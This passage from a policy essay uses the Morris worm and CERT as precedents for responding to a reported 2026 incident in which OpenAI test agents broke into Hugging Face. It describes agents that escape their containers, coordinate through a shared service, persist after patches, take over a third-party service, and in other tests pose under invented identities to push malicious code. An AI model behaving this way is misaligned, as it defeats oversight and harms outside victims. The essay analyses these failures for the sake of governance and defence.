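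According to the essay, the Morris worm was a useful accident because it was "cheap" and investigators could work out what had happened and why. The messages that OpenAI's agents left each other could be just as instructive as Morris's code. Hostile attackers will not explain their methods, so a country should build its ability to respond while it is still dealing with domestic accidents. The foundation fears that lawmakers will instead ban whole categories of experiment, which would slow progress without making anyone safer.

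The case for making good use of accidents that do little damage is convincing, and the history of CERT supports it. The warning about bans is less relevant than it sounds. None of the ideas that lawmakers and witnesses put forward that autumn would have banned tests of a model's hacking ability, and one would have required more testing. A country can also build a response team while restricting how companies run dangerous tests.

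The argument also depends on the next accident doing little damage. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* includes a 2025 pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters. Their median estimate of the chance that a worm attack would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they were asked to assume that AI had made the ability to write elite exploits widely available. A small survey about a hypothetical is weak evidence for any particular figure, but it is a reason not to count on a long series of harmless accidents to learn from.

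### An ordinary security failure

Some security specialists think that the comparison makes the incident sound more novel than it was. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) points out that OpenAI put its agents in separate containers but gave them all access to one shared service, which was connected to the internet. Many of the agents used the same credential. Agents that can all write to the same place can exchange messages there, even if nobody intended it. He notes that designers of web browsers have long assumed that an attacker will eventually break out of the sandbox, and they add further barriers for when that happens.

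Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* makes a similar case. Most of the agents' recorded actions failed, and the techniques that worked were familiar from human attacks. OpenAI may have needed to remove the models' behavioural safeguards for the test, but it should then have relied more on isolation, separate credentials and automatic shutdown. Recorded Future sells security services, so it can profit from this advice, but OpenAI's own account of the missed alerts supports it.

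The experts in Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) mostly agreed that existing security practices still work. Attacks have become faster and larger in scale, and an AI agent can keep trying routes that a person would give up on. In July, the title of the SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things* summed up the mood of its expert panel.

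If these critics are right, the Morris worm becomes a better precedent. It too got in through carelessness, using a test feature left switched on, a missing length check and bad passwords. Ordinary failures like these can justify an institution when they are widespread and keep recurring, and CERT spent much of its early years helping sites deal with them.

But the critics' view weakens the case for a new body that deals only with AI. If agents break in by stealing credentials and exploiting unpatched software, the victims mostly need the help that CISA and CERT/CC already offer, with enough staff to provide it. A specialist AI body would be more useful on the developer's side, helping to work out why a model behaved as it did.

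### Response or prevention

Other commentators think responding after the fact is the wrong goal. Andrew Rubin, who runs the security company Illumio, told Axios in *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* that organisations no longer have time to detect and investigate an attack before the damage is done. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, notes that the immediate consequences were limited but could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid. CERT's first case took ten days, which would be too long for the operator of a failing power station.

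On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill along these lines in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, it would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down.

This probably would not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI could have stopped the test on 27 June, when its staff traced an alert to it, but they decided they did not need to. A switch is useful only if somebody recognises when to use it. A rule about when a developer must stop would have been more relevant, and OpenAI has since adopted one for itself.

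Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, writes that AI developers had long expected such an incident, and that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent it (Toner 2026). Horatau's criticism suggests that better isolation would have made this break-in much less likely. They can both be right, because engineers know a good deal about limiting what a program can reach but much less about making sure that a capable model does not look for a way out.

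That suggests binding rules and a response team should handle different problems. Rules can require isolation, monitoring and a duty to stop, because companies know how to do those things. But nobody has a method that stops models from misbehaving, so rules can't require one. Some models will therefore misbehave where the barriers are weak, and somebody will have to respond. The argument that response is too slow is a good reason to add rules, but not to do without a response team.

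### Evidence in the developer's hands

Every computer the worm infected held a copy of it, so researchers at several universities could take it apart without asking Morris for anything, and they finished within two days. By contrast, anyone who wants to study OpenAI's research model needs OpenAI's permission.

Victims do hold part of the evidence. In a timeline quoted by Schneier on Security, Hugging Face reconstructs about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July. Much of the timeline comes from logs that the agents left on another company's code-testing service, which they had taken over and used as a base. Hugging Face recovered those logs while fighting the intrusion and used them to work out how the agents got in and what they took.

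Hugging Face could not have learned from its own machines that OpenAI's staff had seen warnings in June. A team like CERT, which depends on what victims choose to share, could therefore have helped Hugging Face a great deal without finding the cause. When a model escapes and harms nobody outside, there may be no victim to ask, and an outside team would need either the developer's cooperation or a legal right to its logs.

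### Whether there is anything to patch

Keith Bostic's first fixes for the worm still worked the next day, but OpenAI's agents were back on the internet by another route three days after the company's repair of 5 July. Horatau adds that the clean-up left behind material that a different model later used to regain administrator access.

A month before the break-in, an expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) explained why this might become normal. Earlier worms each depended on a particular bug, the expert said, so fixing it stopped them, but a worm that runs on an AI model can try any bug it finds. This slightly oversimplifies the Morris worm, which had four ways in, but all four were written into its code and defenders could close them one by one.

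Still, CERT could not fix every weakness with a patch. Two of the worm's routes, guessed passwords and trusted logins, depended on people's habits, and administrators were still working on the password problem years later. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is to limit what they can access. Duncan Greatwood, head of the security company Xage, told Nextgov/FCW that government agencies should not rely on telling an agent what to avoid, but should use separate technical controls that prevent it from reaching systems or changing data without authorisation. This approach treats the model's behaviour as a permanent hazard, much as CERT came to treat careless users.

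Where a patch does exist, defenders may have less time to install it. Joyce thinks organisations should now install manufacturers' updates on internet-facing devices immediately, without testing them first, because AI lets attackers exploit a newly published flaw so quickly. He accepts that this will sometimes cause an outage. A response team could check updates for everyone, so that thousands of small organisations would not have to choose between testing too slowly and not testing at all.

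### Developers reporting on themselves

CERT learned of most break-ins from the victims. Even they were reluctant to report them, though they had at worst failed to fix a security flaw. Stoll observed in 1988 that everyone wanted to hear about other people's problems but few would write about their own.

AI developers have more to lose by reporting incidents, because a report may be an admission that their own system attacked somebody. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit and subpoenas, and a senator wants developers to be criminally liable for what their agents do. These threats might make companies more careful with their tests, but they also give company lawyers a reason to advise silence about an incident that no outsider has noticed. CERT avoided this conflict by having no power to punish anyone. An AI body would find that harder to copy if Congress also expects it to enforce rules.

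The record so far is mixed. The Foundation for American Innovation says disclosure by AI developers is voluntary, at an early stage, and dependent on reputation and good faith. It also complains that the truth about Hugging Face emerged only weeks later, in a conference talk. That complaint is unfair to OpenAI, which named its own models five days after Hugging Face's notice, although its engineers did give more detail about the agents' message board at the conferences in August.

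Testers outside the companies can fill part of the gap. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions on the public internet in 10 of its 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source program to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The institute was reporting its own failure to contain the agents, which caused it some embarrassment but did not lose it any customers. But it can report only what happens in its own tests, and developers run many more.

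### Speed

The July intrusion left defenders time to respond, contrary to claims that AI leaves none. Axios relays a report that the models needed only hours for work that would take a human hacker weeks, but the actions that Hugging Face recovered span more than four days, and its staff detected the intruders and shut them out.

The time it takes to build institutions is a bigger worry. CERT opened in five weeks, but the international network around it took about 15 years, and the Foundation for American Innovation doubts that anyone has that long now. Experts told Axios that freely downloadable models would within months match what OpenAI's had done. So far the government has been slower than in 1988. On 5 December, 137 days after OpenAI's announcement, the White House had a task force that was waiting for a report. At the same point after the worm, in March 1989, CERT had been taking calls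 for three months and the Energy Department was setting up its own team.

On the other hand, AI responders can start with a shared catalogue of vulnerabilities, working arrangements for disclosure and the more than 800 teams in FIRST, whereas the founders of CERT had only their own contacts to build on. If most AI break-ins use familiar techniques, much of the 15 years' work is already done.

### Rivalry

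Most of the people who fought the worm in 1988 worked at universities and laboratories that did not compete for customers, and one agency paid for much of their research. The leading AI developers compete for the same customers. Greg Brockman of OpenAI hopes the incident will bring the industry together because everyone's interests are "very aligned", which is probably true of defending against hackers. FIRST had similar worries about companies in the 1990s, and those faded as people moved between employers. But security firms in FIRST were sharing facts about attackers, whereas an AI developer would have to share facts about its own unreleased product.

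Schneier doubts that rules could work across borders. In Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, he argues that export controls, kill switches and pauses are futile because most apply in only one country and do not affect models that people run on their own computers. He points to Kimi K3, a free model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which he says rivals American models. He would rather make sure defenders have the best models available. Hugging Face had to analyse the attack with a Chinese model because the American ones refused to help.

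His conclusion is too sweeping. American rules can still improve how American companies run their tests, even when a free Chinese model is available, and the test that went wrong in July was an American company's. His point about access for defenders is stronger, and governments may soon restrict that access further. Recorded Future notes that the US Commerce Department temporarily put export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and that China has reportedly considered similar limits on its own models.

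Schneier also asked his readers to imagine that the models had belonged to a Chinese company, which he thought would have caused an international crisis. For five days in July, the attack was public but Hugging Face did not know who was behind it. In a tenser case, officials might have spent those days guessing who was responsible. Direct contact between national response teams could shorten that period. There is some precedent for this in 2004, when Chinese, Japanese and Korean teams held a joint exercise while hackers from their countries were attacking each other's sites. But those teams were dealing with private hackers, whereas a team that contacted Beijing or Washington about an unreleased model would be asking for a leading company's secrets, and perhaps for military ones.
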